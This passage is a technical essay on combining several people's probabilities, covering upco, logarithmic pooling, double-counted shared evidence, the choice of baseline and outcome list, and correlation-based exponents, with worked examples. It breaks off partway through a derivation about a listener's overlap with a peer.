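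Easwaran and colleagues correct this by giving Q and R weights of one half, which means taking the square root of each one's odds before multiplying. The square roots multiply to 2.25, and P ends at 90%. Dividing by a baseline gives the same result, because Q and R share all their evidence after they meet, so their baseline is 69%. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) likewise explains the exponents of one half in a two-person logarithmic pool as a discount for evidence that reached both people and so appears in the product twice.

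The weights of one half work only because Q and R have the same information after they meet. Suppose instead that Q has heard R's opinion but R has not heard Q's, so Q is at 69% and R is still at 60%. Upco then takes P to 93%, and weights of one half take her to 88%. She should ignore R and go to 90%, because Q's opinion already includes R's.

Repeated conversations make the error grow. If Q and R meet a second time and apply upco again, they go from 69% to 84%. A third meeting takes them to 96% and a fourth to 99.8%, although neither has learned anything since the first. The same problem occurs in networks of sensors that exchange estimates. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) describes how networks that fail to account for common information become overconfident and wrong, which engineers call "rumor propagation" or "data incest". It names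 two sources of common information: messages that reach a machine by more than one route, and the use of the same model by every machine. Experts who rely on the same model of the world share the second kind even if they have never spoken.

Some networks solve the problem with a *channel filter*, which records what two machines have already told each other so that they can divide it out next time. Q and R could do the same by remembering that they left their first meeting at 69%, or odds of 2.25. When they meet again, each multiplies 2.25 by 2.25, divides by the remembered 2.25, and stays at 69%. This works if information has only one route between any two members. If P hears from two people who have both talked to R, she needs to know how much of each opinion came from R, and they may not be able to tell her. An easier way to prevent the problem is to have everyone write down a probability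 before hearing anyone else's.

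## Choosing which question to pool

Before people write down their probabilities, someone has to choose the list of possibilities. This choice can change the result as much as the choice of pooling rule, and it affects both upco and the logarithmic pool.

Carol, who had no idea when Bob's birthday was, reached 50% for 8 April when she multiplied over all 365 days, but stayed at 1/365 when she asked only whether it was 8 April. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool gives 50% on the list of days and 5% on the yes-or-no question. Easwaran and colleagues add that the yes-or-no answers are inconsistent. If Carol asks the question separately for every day of the year, upco gives her 1/365 for each of Alice's two dates and zero for every other day. Her probabilities then sum to 2/365, when they should sum to 1.

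The pooled probability of one possibility should often depend on the reports for the others. Suppose two spectators watch a race between horses A, B and C, and both give each horse 1/3. Neither has learned anything, so pooling should leave their probabilities unchanged. If instead each has strong separate evidence that B beat C, both still give A 1/3, but they give B almost 2/3 and C almost nothing. Upco then raises B to about 80% and lowers A to about 20%. Any rule that makes the spectators more confident in B has to lower A, because C has hardly any probability left to lose. A rule that used only the two reports for A would give A the same probability in both cases.

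### Splitting an outcome in two

Sometimes the list of outcomes affects the result when it shouldn't. Suppose two analysts with separate evidence each give a 60% probability that a minister will resign this year. Upco multiplies their odds and gets 69%. If the list separates a resignation in the first half of the year from one in the second half, and both analysts consider these equally likely, each reports 30%, 30% and 40%. The products are 0.09, 0.09 and 0.16, so the pooled probability that the minister resigns falls to 53%. If the list divides the resignation into ten equally likely periods, it falls to 18%.

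The analysts haven't changed their minds, but the probability that upco treats as neutral is now different. By default, upco treats a report as no evidence if it gives every possibility on the list the same probability. On the yes-or-no list, such a report gives a resignation 50%, so 60% counts as evidence for it. On the list of three, such a report gives a resignation 2/3, so 60% counts as evidence against it.

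Easwaran and colleagues suggest keeping the old break-even point by giving the three possibilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and dividing each product by the matching figure. This gives 0.36, 0.36 and 0.32, and the probability of a resignation returns to 69%. They link the difficulty to old worries about the principle of insufficient reason, which gives different answers depending on how one divides the possibilities. They don't try to solve that problem, but their correction works with any break-even distribution the user chooses.

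The shared baseline is a better choice than any default. Suppose that all n analysts and the baseline divide the resignation between the periods in the same proportions. Each period's proportion then appears n times in the product of the reports and n − 1 times in the divisor, so one copy remains after division. The proportions sum to one, so splitting the resignation by period doesn't change its pooled probability.

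Splitting an outcome also leaves the logarithmic pool's result unchanged if everyone agrees on the split, because the weights sum to one, but the result does change if people disagree. Suppose two analysts each give a resignation a 60% chance, but one is 90% sure that it would come in the first half of the year and the other is 90% sure that it would come in the second. For a resignation in the first half, a resignation in the second half and no resignation, the first analyst reports 54%, 6% and 40%, and the second reports 6%, 54% and 40%. The geometric averages are 0.18, 0.18 and 0.40, so the pool gives a resignation only a 47% chance. This is reasonable if each analyst has good evidence against the other's half of the year, but it is a mistake if they were guessing about the timing, in which case they should have been asked only whether there would be a resignation.

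### Two people and a fair die

A common objection to upco uses the example of a fair die. If two people each give a probability of 1/6 that it will land on six, which is odds of 1 to 5, upco multiplies their odds and gets 1 to 25, a probability of 3.8%. But learning that someone else also thinks the die is fair is no reason to expect fewer sixes.

One reply is to pool over the six faces. Each face has a product of 1/36, and rescaling returns each to 1/6. Another is to keep the yes-or-no question and move the break-even point to 1/6. Dividing the odds of 1/25 by 1/5 then gives 1/5 again.

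Only the second reply works in general. Suppose both people know the die is loaded so that six has a probability of 10% and each other face 18%. Pooling over the six faces lowers the probability of a six to 5.8%, while dividing by the shared baseline odds of 1/9 correctly leaves it at 10%. Pooling over the faces gave upco the right answer in the first case only because the faces of a fair die are equally probable.

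### A list fine enough to contain the evidence

Dietrich blamed the conflict between evidence that one member receives and evidence that everyone receives on a list of possibilities that is not detailed enough. If each possibility specifies whether each person's evidence occurred, then all the evidence only rules possibilities out.

Suppose everyone starts with the same nonzero probabilities p(x) over a finite list of possibilities. Person i learns that the truth lies in some set Eᵢ of them, updates by Bayes' rule, and reports a probability for every item on the list. Baccelli and Stewart (2020) prove in *Support for Geometric Pooling* that logarithmic pooling, with positive weights that sum to one, then gives exactly the result of conditioning p on everyone's evidence together.

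The proof is short. If x is compatible with everybody's evidence, person i reports p(x)/p(Eᵢ), and the weighted product is

[p(x) / p(E₁)]^w₁ × … × [p(x) / p(Eₙ)]^wₙ = p(x) / [p(E₁)^w₁ × … × p(Eₙ)^wₙ]

because the weights sum to one. The denominator is the same for every x, so it disappears in the rescaling. If x is incompatible with anyone's evidence, that person reports zero and the product is zero. The pool therefore keeps the starting probabilities of the possibilities that nobody has ruled out and rescales them, which is what updating on all the evidence does.

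The proof doesn't assume conditional independence, and the result holds regardless of who shares evidence with whom or how people are weighted. The best-informed person can therefore have the smallest weight without any loss. Upco keeps the same possibilities, but we still have to divide by the surplus copies of p(x), as Dietrich does.

Neyman's coin shows why the list matters. When the two experts pooled their opinions about tomorrow's flip logarithmically, they got 2/3, even if they had seen different flips and the answer should have been 3/4. Suppose instead that each expert reports a probability for every sequence of three flips, where the first expert saw the first flip, the second expert saw the second, and the third is tomorrow's.

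| Sequence | Starting probability | First expert | Second expert | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| HHT | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| HTH | 1/12 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1/12 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| THH | 1/12 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| THT | 1/12 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| TTH | 1/12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TTT | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pool now gives tomorrow's heads 3/4. If both experts had seen the first flip, their columns would be identical and the pool would give 2/3. Both answers are right. (Upco would give 90% for separate flips, because it squares the starting probabilities.)

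The method fails when applied only to tomorrow's flip because each expert's evidence makes heads more probable without ruling out tails, and a report of 2/3 could come from either flip. Baccelli and Stewart make the general point that different pieces of evidence can lead to the same probability for an event, so a listener who hears only that probability can't tell which piece the expert received.

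With a detailed enough list, the logarithmic pool can also give the answer to a yes-or-no question a probability outside the range of the individual reports. In Baccelli and Stewart's example, there are four equally probable states. One person learns that the truth is state 1, 2 or 3, so she gives the event "state 1 or 3" probability 2/3. Another learns that it is state 1 or 4, so he gives the event probability 1/2. Only state 1 is compatible with what both know, so the pool gives the event probability 1. Baccelli and Stewart prove that, in their setting, this happens for some event exactly when nobody has all of the group's evidence. If one person has it all, the pool is the same as her opinion.

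In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg are less impressed. Harmonic pooling, which replaces each pair of probabilities a and b by ab/(a + b) and rescales, gives the same correct answers, so these cases don't single out the logarithmic pool. And if the starting probabilities contain no zeros, the zeros in a full report reveal the evidence. The second expert's column shows that she saw the second flip land heads, and it would be easier to ask her what she saw.

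The second objection seems to rule out using the theorem as a method, since even forty flips have more than a trillion possible sequences. The theorem is more useful as a diagnosis of why people count evidence twice. They pool on a question too coarse to show what the evidence was.

If the two people start from different probabilities, the result is the logarithmic pool of their starting probabilities, updated on both people's evidence. This agrees with Dietrich's advice to pool starting probabilities logarithmically, but it won't suit a listener who wants to use the other person's evidence while keeping her own starting probabilities.

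### Hypotheses about chance

The question of how the event comes about lies between the yes-or-no question and the list of every sequence. Easwaran and colleagues imagine an urn that contains fair coins and coins biased two to one in favour of heads. P and Q draw one coin that will be flipped tomorrow, and each has separate evidence about the mix in the urn. Both give heads 60%. Upco raises this to 69%, which can't be right, because they know that no coin in the urn has a chance of heads above 2/3.

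Their evidence is about the coin, so they should pool their opinions about the coin. Someone who gives heads 60% must be 60% confident that the coin is biased, since 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/2 = 0.6. Upco raises this confidence to 69%, and the probability of heads becomes

0.692 × 2/3 + 0.308 × 1/2 = 0.615

Easwaran and colleagues print this last figure as 63%, but their numbers give 61.5%. If ten people all say 60%, the result is 66.4%, and it never passes 2/3 no matter how many more people say 60%.

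Pooling over a finer list of possibilities makes the answer worse here. If P and Q pool over the four combinations of coin and outcome, they get 71% for heads. Multiplying their probabilities treats each person's opinion as evidence about how a given coin will land, and neither has any such evidence.

Easwaran and colleagues say that P should use the coarser list if she thinks Q's opinions depend only on which coarse possibility is true, not on which of its subdivisions is. She can pool over the coarse list and then use Jeffrey conditioning to adjust her opinions about the subdivisions. They prove that this loses nothing compared with conditioning on Q's full report.

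Their example is a hike with the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wrote that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. P and Putnam see a distant tree. P gives beech, elm, fir and spruce 60%, 10%, 10% and 20%, and Putnam gives them 30%, 30%, 30% and 10%. P assumes that Putnam can tell a deciduous tree from a conifer but can't make finer distinctions. She therefore pools 70% with 60% for "deciduous" and gets 78%. She keeps her own proportions within each group and ends with 67%, 11%, 7% and 15%. If she pooled over all four species, Putnam's numbers would move fir ahead of spruce, even though he probably can't tell them apart.

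### Upco as a way of adding evidence

Pettigrew and Weisberg explain in *Updating on the evidence of others* why hypotheses about chance suit upco so well. Let h be a hypothesis about a coin's bias. One person starts with probabilities p(h) and sees evidence E, and the other starts with q(h) and sees F. Before rescaling, their opinions are p(h) × P(E | h) and q(h) × P(F | h). Upco multiplies them:

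p(h) × q(h) × P(E | h) × P(F | h)

If E and F are independent given the bias, the product of the last two factors is P(E, F | h), so the result is the same as starting from p × q and updating on both people's evidence. If the second person started by treating all biases as equally probable, q drops out, and the first person has in effect updated on F without hearing what it was. If q was uneven but the first person knows it, she can divide it out.

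This also removes a weakness in Dietrich's derivation, which required the group to accept each member's reading of her evidence. The hypothesis that the coin has a 70% chance of heads fixes the probability of any run of tosses, so people who treat it as a statement about chance can't disagree about that probability.

If the first person doesn't know q, upco leaves her with a compromise between the two starting points. *Updating on the evidence of others* defends this compromise for cases where people's hunches can be treated as data. For example, someone who leans towards a high chance of heads may start with the opinion a neutral person would have after seeing one head, and someone who leans the other way may start with the opinion a neutral person would have after seeing one tail. Upco then gives the opinion of a neutral person who has seen one of each. A listener who thinks the other person's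 hunches are worthless would not want this compromise.

This invented example compares the lists. Two people start by treating every possible bias of a coin as equally probable. One sees 9 heads in 10 tosses, and the other sees 8 heads in 10 different tosses. The first then gives heads on the next toss a probability of 83.3%, and the second gives it 75%. Someone who started the same way and saw all twenty tosses would give it 81.8%.

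| List over which they pool | Upco | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| Heads or tails on the next toss | 93.8% | 79.5% |
| The coin's bias | 81.8% | 79.2% |
| Every sequence of the 21 tosses | 95.3% | 81.8% |

Upco gives the right answer for the biases and the logarithmic pool gives it for the sequences, but neither does for the question the two people want to answer. If both had watched the same ten tosses, upco over the biases would count the tosses twice, while the logarithmic pool would be right on all three lists.

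The 79.2% is also the arithmetic mean of 83.3% and 75%. In *Geometric Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg show that geometrically pooling opinions about the coin's bias in effect averages the two samples, here as if the pair had seen 8.5 heads in 10 tosses. When the samples are the same size and the starting probabilities belong to a common family that includes the uniform one, this gives the same forecast for the next toss as averaging the two forecasts arithmetically (linear pooling).

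### A layperson with two experts

A layperson often has no evidence of her own and hears different probabilities from two experts. Taking the midpoint of the two conflicts with trusting each expert.

Suppose that if she heard only the first expert's probability, Q, she would adopt it, and that she would do the same with the second expert's probability, R. If they differ, she plans to take the midpoint. Imagine that the first expert says 80%. She moves to 80%, and a consistent person must expect her next opinion to average her present one. As her next opinion will be the midpoint of 80% and R, she must expect R to average 80% as well. In general, she expects R to average Q once she knows Q, and Q to average R once she knows R. The expected value of Q × R is then equal to the expected value of Q² and also to that of R². It follows that

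expected value of (Q − R)² = 0

She must therefore be certain that the experts will never differ. Dawid and colleagues proved in 1995 that this holds for any weighted average with positive weights. *Updating on the evidence of others* reports Zhang's generalisation to every rule whose result always lies strictly between two different reports. These rules include the logarithmic pool when the question is yes-or-no.

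Multiplication avoids the problem. If the layperson and both experts started from the same probability, and the experts' evidence is conditionally independent, she should use Dietrich's formula. When she hears only one expert, she still adopts that expert's opinion.

The argument against averaging is weaker when the experts have read the same material. If a layperson expects two experts to disagree about the same evidence, she must think that at least one of them sometimes misjudges it. So when one of them says 80%, she shouldn't simply adopt that figure, since it may partly reflect the expert's error. The proof assumes that she fully trusts each expert, so it doesn't rule out averaging in this case.

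### Same evidence, different judgments

Easwaran and colleagues treat disagreement over shared evidence the same way as the urn. They adapt a case from Christensen about two meteorologists who have the same weather data and training. P gives rain a probability of 55% and Q gives it 45%. Suppose both are certain that the data support either 60% or 40%, and each is 75% confident that she has read them correctly. Then P's probability is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%, and Q's is 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 40% = 45%.

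The meteorologists have the same evidence about rain, but each interpreted the data herself. If their mistakes are independent, they should pool their opinions about what the data support. Here those opinions cancel out, and both meteorologists move to 50%. If both had said 55%, they would become 90% confident that the data support 60%, and would put the chance of rain at 58%. Applying upco directly to rain gives a similar 60%. With ten meteorologists at 55%, pooling opinions about what the data support gives just under 60%, but upco on rain gives 88%.

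One colleague may also be a better judge than the other. If P is certain that the data support 55%, while Q is only one-third confident of that and otherwise thinks they support 40%, they again report 55% and 45%. But if they pool their opinions about what the data support, P stays at 55% and Q moves to 55%.

When the shared evidence settles the matter completely, the two questions are the same. In Christensen's best-known case, friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, and one gets $43 each while another gets $45. They all see the same bill but do the arithmetic separately. Upco is safe to use on the amounts themselves here, provided that no wrong answer is especially likely.

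The result depends on which probabilities the evidence might support, and for most forecasts nobody can say what those are. Suppose the experts who say 10%, 10% and 20% share all their evidence, and it must support either 5% or 25%. The first two are then each 25% confident in the higher figure, and the third is 75% confident in it. Upco combines these into 25% confidence in the higher figure, so the pooled probability is 10%. If the candidates are instead 2% and 50%, the same three reports give a pooled probability of 3.1%.

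A list of two candidates is crude. It is more natural to suppose that each expert has a bell curve over the log odds that the evidence supports, centred close to her own reported figure. The product of three bell curves of equal width is another bell curve, centred on the average of the three centres. If the curves are narrow, that gives about 12.7%, the logarithmic pool. So upco over what the evidence supports gives nearly the same result as logarithmic pooling over the event. If the widths differ, each expert's weight is inversely proportional to the square of her curve's width, so experts who are surer of their reading count for more.

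This model is also less sensitive to double counting. If the experts learned their methods from the same teacher and tend to make the same mistakes, upco makes the final curve too narrow but doesn't move its centre. The choice of scale still matters, because bell curves over probabilities would give the arithmetic mean, 13.3%.

### Does the evidence support one number?

All of this assumes that the evidence supports a particular probability, which people can estimate well or badly. Easwaran and colleagues treat that probability as an expert the meteorologists would defer to if they knew it, and acknowledge that Lasonen-Aarnio criticised this way of thinking in 2013. The restaurant bill has a correct answer and the coin has a definite bias, but it's much less clear that mixed evidence about a coup or an election supports exactly 14%.

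This is the dispute between Feldman and Savage over whether reasonable people with the same evidence can disagree. If Savage was right, P's 55% and Q's 45% may both be reasonable, and there is no single correct probability for them to estimate. Baccelli and Stewart quote a related remark by Robert Aumann from 1976, that reconciling people's probabilities makes sense as an implicit exchange of information, but not if the differences are innate.

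Dogramaci and Horowitz argued in 2016 that we need the stricter view. They think the best explanation for why people press one another to be rational is that it lets us share the work of gathering evidence. If there is only one correct reading of any evidence, I can adopt your conclusion without checking how you got there. *Updating on the evidence of others* replies that people need only know one another's starting probabilities, which they can divide out. Any shared starting point would do, just as a country can drive on either side of the road as long as everyone knows which.

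That reply works for private evidence about chances, where the hypotheses fix how probable the evidence is. It doesn't help two people who have the same file and disagree about how strong it is, because there is no separate evidence to recover.

P can ask the more modest question of what she herself would conclude if she went through the data again with more time and fewer mistakes, and this may still have a well-defined answer. Q's 45% is evidence about that answer to the extent that Q reasons as P does, so P has to judge how different Q's standards are.

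For the three experts, the objection makes little difference. If their shared evidence supports a particular probability, 12.7% is a fair estimate of it, and if not, 12.7% is a compromise between reasonable opinions. The objection matters more when people agree. Two meteorologists who both say 55% have a reason to move to 58% only if there is something they both might have misread.

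## Partial overlap and the choice of exponent

The members of most panels have read some of the same papers, picked up some of the same habits of thought and noticed a few things for themselves, and they can't separate what they share from what they don't. If the experts who moved from 2% to 10%, 10% and 20% did so from entirely separate evidence, the pooled probability is 88%. If they have the same evidence and differ only in how they read it, about 12.7% is reasonable. Most panels need a way to choose a figure in between.

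The usual device is an exponent. Write B for the odds of the shared baseline and oddsᵢ for the odds that person i reports:

pooled odds = B × (odds₁ / B)^w × … × (oddsₙ / B)^w

Each ratio oddsᵢ / B is the likelihood ratio of what person i knows beyond the baseline, and the exponent w determines how much weight it gets. Setting w = 1 gives Dietrich's multiplicative formula. With w = 1/n, B cancels, leaving the geometric mean of the reported odds, which is the equal-weight logarithmic pool.

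There is another way to write the same rule. If G stands for the odds of the equal-weight logarithmic pool, then

pooled odds = B × (G / B)^(n × w)

So one can average the experts' evidence and then raise the average to the power nw. When nw is above one, this is *extremizing*, which means pushing a pooled forecast away from a reference point. The result depends heavily on the reference point. With nw = 1.5, pushing 12.7% away from 2% gives 28%, but pushing it away from 50% gives 5.3%.

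Allard, Comunian and Renard (2012), in *Probability Aggregation Methods in Geoscience*, review such rules for earth scientists, who might combine core samples and a seismic survey to judge what kind of rock lies at some spot. They show that if the exponents sum to one (here, nw = 1), the baseline drops out and the pool keeps any probability that all the sources agree on. If the sum is above one, the pool is further from the baseline than the probability they agree on, and if it is below one, the pool is closer. A sum below one would suit experts who all have the same evidence and tend to overreact to it.

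With more than two possibilities, the exponents apply to probabilities instead of odds, and the baseline probability gets the exponent 1 − nw. In an example from Allard and colleagues, the baseline gives three possibilities 60%, 30% and 10%. One source gives each a third, and another gives them 60%, 15% and 25%. With w = 1, the third possibility gets 62.5%, since both sources raised it well above 10%. Multiplying odds and then rescaling gives 54.3%, which doesn't match Bayes' rule for conditionally independent sources.

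### Deriving the exponent from a correlation

Suppose each expert sees a signal xᵢ, a number that summarises everything she has learned since the baseline. The signals are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of d/2 if the event is going to happen and −d/2 if it isn't, so a larger d means better information. Given whether the event happens, any two signals have correlation r, which is zero under conditional independence.

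The log likelihood ratio of one signal is the difference between the logarithms of the two bell curves:

−(xᵢ − d/2)² / 2 + (xᵢ + d/2)² / 2 = d × xᵢ

An expert who follows Bayes' rule therefore reports odds with ln(oddsᵢ / B) = d × xᵢ.

For the whole group, only the average of the signals matters. The gaps between the signals have the same distribution whether or not the event happens, and they are independent of the average, so they are no evidence either way. The average has a mean of d/2 or −d/2 and a variance of (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. The same subtraction of bell curves, now with this variance, gives the log likelihood ratio of all the signals together:

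d × average / variance = (d × x₁ + … + d × xₙ) / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Each term d × xᵢ is one expert's reported evidence. The group should add the experts' evidence and multiply the sum by

w = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The exponent w is 1 when r is zero, and it approaches 1/n as r approaches 1. For three experts and r = 0.5, w is 1/2. The product of their likelihood ratios is 363, and its square root is 19.1. Multiplying the starting odds of 1/49 by 19.1 gives odds of 0.39, or a probability of 28%.

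The table shows the pooled probability for the same three reports under different correlations and starting probabilities. The last row is a limiting case, because perfectly correlated experts would all give the same report.

| Correlation r | Exponent w | Start at 1% | Start at 2% | Start at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 96.8% | 88.1% | 52.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 75.4% | 57.9% | 31.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 35.6% | 28.0% | 19.5% |
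| 0.8 | 0.38 | 18.0% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 0.33 | 12.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% |

The starting probability matters less as the correlation rises. Even a modest correlation has a large effect. Raising r from 0 to 0.2 lowers the answer from 88% to 58%.

We can read r as the share of each expert's evidence that the others also have. If each expert's log likelihood ratio is the sum of a common part and a private part, both normally distributed, then r is the common part's share of the variance. So r = 0.5 means that about half of what each expert has learned since the 2% baseline is shared with the others. The correlation also covers dependence that a list of shared evidence would miss, such as that between the two pollsters with the same faulty method. If a panel can name some of its shared evidence, that evidence belongs in the baseline, and r should describe only the remaining dependence.

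Itemising would have given the same 28% if all three experts had read one argument with a likelihood ratio of 4.4 and shared nothing else. On the log scale, that argument is three quarters of the average expert's evidence, although r = 0.5 means that only half is shared on average. The formula implies more sharing here because all three reports are well above 2%, and three people are more likely to have read the same strong argument than to have each found strong separate evidence for an unlikely event.

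The reports are also evidence about r. If d is 2, an expert's log likelihood ratio averages 2 when the event is going to happen, close to the average of 1.96 here. But two independent experts of that quality would typically report likelihood ratios that differ by a factor of nine or ten, and the largest gap here is a factor of 2.25. With a smaller d, such close reports would be normal, but it would be surprising for all three to be so far above the baseline. Three reports are too few to be sure, but close agreement far from the baseline is a reason to suspect a high correlation (or a wrong baseline).

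### The effective number of experts

Since each expert's evidence counts w times, n dependent experts provide as much evidence as nw independent ones. This is the *effective number of experts*:

nw = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The reciprocal of the effective number of experts is r + (1 − r)/n, which is greater than r if r is below 1. The effective number is therefore less than 1/r, however many experts one asks.

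| Correlation r | 3 experts | 10 experts | 100 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.247 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, studied the same problem for sources that estimate a quantity with jointly normal errors. By the same arithmetic, if each estimate has an error variance of 1 and each pair of errors has correlation r, the average of n estimates has a variance of r + (1 − r)/n, which never falls below r. Clemen and Winkler describe the resulting upper bounds on precision as "remarkably low" and note that the value of one more source can drop rapidly. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, explain this result geometrically. They call it surprising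 that an additional expert who is correlated with the existing ones usually adds very little.

Suppose a decision maker keeps finding experts whose average evidence equals that of the original three, and r is 0.5. Going from three experts to ten raises her probability from 28% to 42%, and no number of experts would raise it above 51%. Three experts with the same reports as the original three but a correlation of 0.2 would put it at 58%. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, shows that m dependent experts are equivalent to k independent ones, where k is at most m, and concludes that we need either training that makes experts' opinions more independent or methods that model the dependence.

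The limit exists because the decision maker hears only probabilities and can't separate the common part of each expert's evidence from the private part. If she could, she would count every new expert's private evidence in full, and the total would grow without limit. Even with three experts who share half their evidence, she would have a third more evidence, on average, if she were told the common part than if she had only their reports. So when a panel can discuss what its members know, that is better than estimating r.

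Easwaran and colleagues also suggest an exponent for dependent peers. If someone thinks her five peers provide only as much evidence as three independent ones, she might give each a weight of 3/5. In the normal model, this corresponds to a correlation of 1/6. If all five say 10% and the baseline is 2%, this weight gives a pooled probability of 77%, compared with 99% for independent peers and 10% for a logarithmic pool.

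The weight of 3/5 applies only to a group of five. Ten peers with the same correlation are equivalent to four independent ones, not six, so each should get a weight of 0.4. The weights also don't remove the need for a baseline. Easwaran and colleagues put them in upco's original formula, whose break-even point is 50%, so five reports of 10% at a weight of 3/5 would give 0.1%.

### News that everyone hears

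The exponent rule is externally Bayesian for every value of w, provided that the baseline includes public news. Suppose everyone learns something with a likelihood ratio of L. Each person's odds become L × oddsᵢ, and the baseline becomes L × B. The ratios oddsᵢ / B don't change, so

new pooled odds = (L × B) × (odds₁ / B)^w × … × (oddsₙ / B)^w = L × old pooled odds

This updates the old pool directly. Allard and colleagues express the same fact by treating the baseline as one more source, with an exponent of 1 − nw. All the exponents then sum to one, as logarithmic pooling requires to be externally Bayesian. The baseline's exponent is negative when the experts together count as more than one independent expert (nw > 1).

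If the baseline stays at 2%, the pooled odds are multiplied by L^(nw) instead of L. With r = 0.5, news with a likelihood ratio of 4 moves the three experts' pooled probability from 28% to 76%, when it should move it to 61%.

Raising the whole pooled figure to a power fails in the same way. If the logarithmic pool's odds are G and one reports G^a, the news turns this into

(L × G)^a = L^a × G^a

which equals L × G^a only if a = 1 or the news is uninformative. For the three experts with a = 1.5, the pool starts at 5.3%. The news should take it to 18%, but pooling the updated reports and extremizing again gives 31%. Anyone who follows a question for months and extremizes from a fixed point will overreact to every public announcement. Moving the baseline avoids this, but somebody then has to keep estimating what people would think on the public evidence alone.

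### Bordley's weights

The general rule with a separate exponent for each expert comes from Bordley (1982), in *A Multiplicative Formula for Aggregating Probability Assessments*. Bordley, who worked at General Motors Research Labs, used the decision maker's own odds as the baseline:

pooled odds = odds₀ × (odds₁ / odds₀)^w₁ × … × (oddsₙ / odds₀)^wₙ

He derived the formula from axioms. According to Allard and colleagues, it is the only rule for yes-or-no questions that is externally Bayesian and meets a few natural conditions, including that the sources don't interact. The weights must be nonnegative but don't have to sum to one.

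Using the decision maker's odds as the baseline is correct if the experts know everything she knows. If she has private evidence, dividing the experts' odds by hers removes evidence that their reports never included. She should then use the shared baseline and treat herself as another expert.

Bordley's weights reflect both an expert's reliability and her correlation with the others, as Easwaran and colleagues note. This makes a weight hard to interpret. An exponent of 0.5 may mean that the expert reacts twice as strongly to her evidence as she should, or that half of her evidence is redundant. The difference matters when the panel grows, because the correction for overreaction stays the same while the correction for redundancy becomes stronger with each new colleague who shares her evidence.

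Earth scientists derived the same formula independently of the literature on experts. Journel (2002) started from the principle that a piece of data makes the same contribution to the odds whether one learns it before or after another piece. That gives w = 1. He then added exponents to allow for dependence, and the result became known as the Tau model. Krishnan (2008) worked out what the exponents should be if one knows the full joint distribution of the data. Allard and colleagues call this an academic exercise, because someone who knew the joint distribution wouldn't need a pooling formula.

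They also show that any result of Bayes' rule can be written in this form if the exponents may vary with the hypothesis and the evidence. Using one fixed exponent per source is a simplifying assumption that holds in some probability models, such as the normal model, but not in others.

### Unequal quality and negative weights

If two experts have signals of different quality, d₁ and d₂, and a correlation of r, the normal model gives them the exponents

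w₁ = (1 − r × d₂/d₁) / (1 − r²)
w₂ = (1 − r × d₁/d₂) / (1 − r²)

When r is zero, both exponents are 1, so the better expert gets no extra weight. When the experts are correlated, the weaker one loses weight faster than the stronger one.

Suppose that both start from 2%, that the better expert now says 20% and the weaker one says 10%, and that the better expert's signal is twice as good (d₁ = 2 and d₂ = 1). These are the results:

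| Correlation r | Better expert's exponent | Weaker expert's exponent | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 58% |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 1.09 | −0.31 | 16% |

At r = 0.5, the weaker expert's signal is a noisy copy of the better expert's, so it adds nothing and one should adopt the better expert's 20%.

Above that, the weaker expert's exponent is negative. If she had stayed at 2% instead of going to 10%, the pooled probability in the last row would have been 24%, not 16%. This can make sense if both experts have heard the same rumour and the weaker one relies on little else. Her 10% then shows that the rumour was persuasive, so it probably accounts for much of the better expert's 20% too, and her report helps to correct for it.

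Using such weights without a long record of both experts' forecasts would be risky. In this example the sign of the exponent depends on whether the correlation is 0.4 or 0.6, and few people could judge that without data. Setting the weaker expert's weight to zero is safer, and Bordley's formula rules out negative weights anyway.

Easwaran and colleagues discuss another kind of negative weight, for someone who regards a political pundit as an "anti-expert", whose confidence in a claim is a reason to doubt it. She should divide her odds by the pundit's instead of multiplying them, which is an exponent of −1. If she is at 50% and he says 80%, she goes to 20%. The weaker expert above is not an anti-expert, because her 10% would be evidence for the event if one heard only her.

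The last row of the table also helps with a puzzle that Easwaran and colleagues leave open, which is that giving a peer a weight above one seems to mean that she undervalues her own evidence. If the listener is at 50%, and a peer with a weight of 2 says 80%, the listener goes to 94%, which is higher than the peer thinks justified. With a single peer, a weight above one always has this implication, so a listener who merely thinks that the peer is well informed should leave the weight at 1. But the better expert in the table has an exponent of 1.09 and doesn't undervalue her evidence. Her weight exceeds one because it is paired with a subtraction for the evidence that she shares with the weaker expert.

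### Dependence on the listener's own opinion

A listener's evidence can also overlap with that of the person she is listening to. *Calibration and the Aggregation of Probabilities* objects that Morris's multiplicative rule gives a decision maker no way to express her beliefs about the dependence between her assessment and the expert's. Morris wanted to spare her from working out how probable each possible report is, but the paper argues that she has to calibrate the expert's information herself, and that doing so properly requires working out those same probabilities.

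The objection applies equally to upco. Easwaran and colleagues accept that a listener's views about correlation should affect how she updates. They leave open whether any simple formula can replace full conditioning when peers are correlated with one another or with the listener.

The alternative is to model the dependence explicitly. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* presents such a model, which is reasonably tractable if the distributions are normal. *Combining Overlapping Information* treats dependence from shared information, for both normal quantities and yes-or-no trials.

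In the normal model used here, the calculation for one listener and one equally good peer is short. Write e for the log likelihood ratio of the listener's own evidence since the baseline, and f for the log likelihood ratio implied by the peer's report. Given what she already knows, the report changes her log odds by

(f − r × e) / (1 + r)

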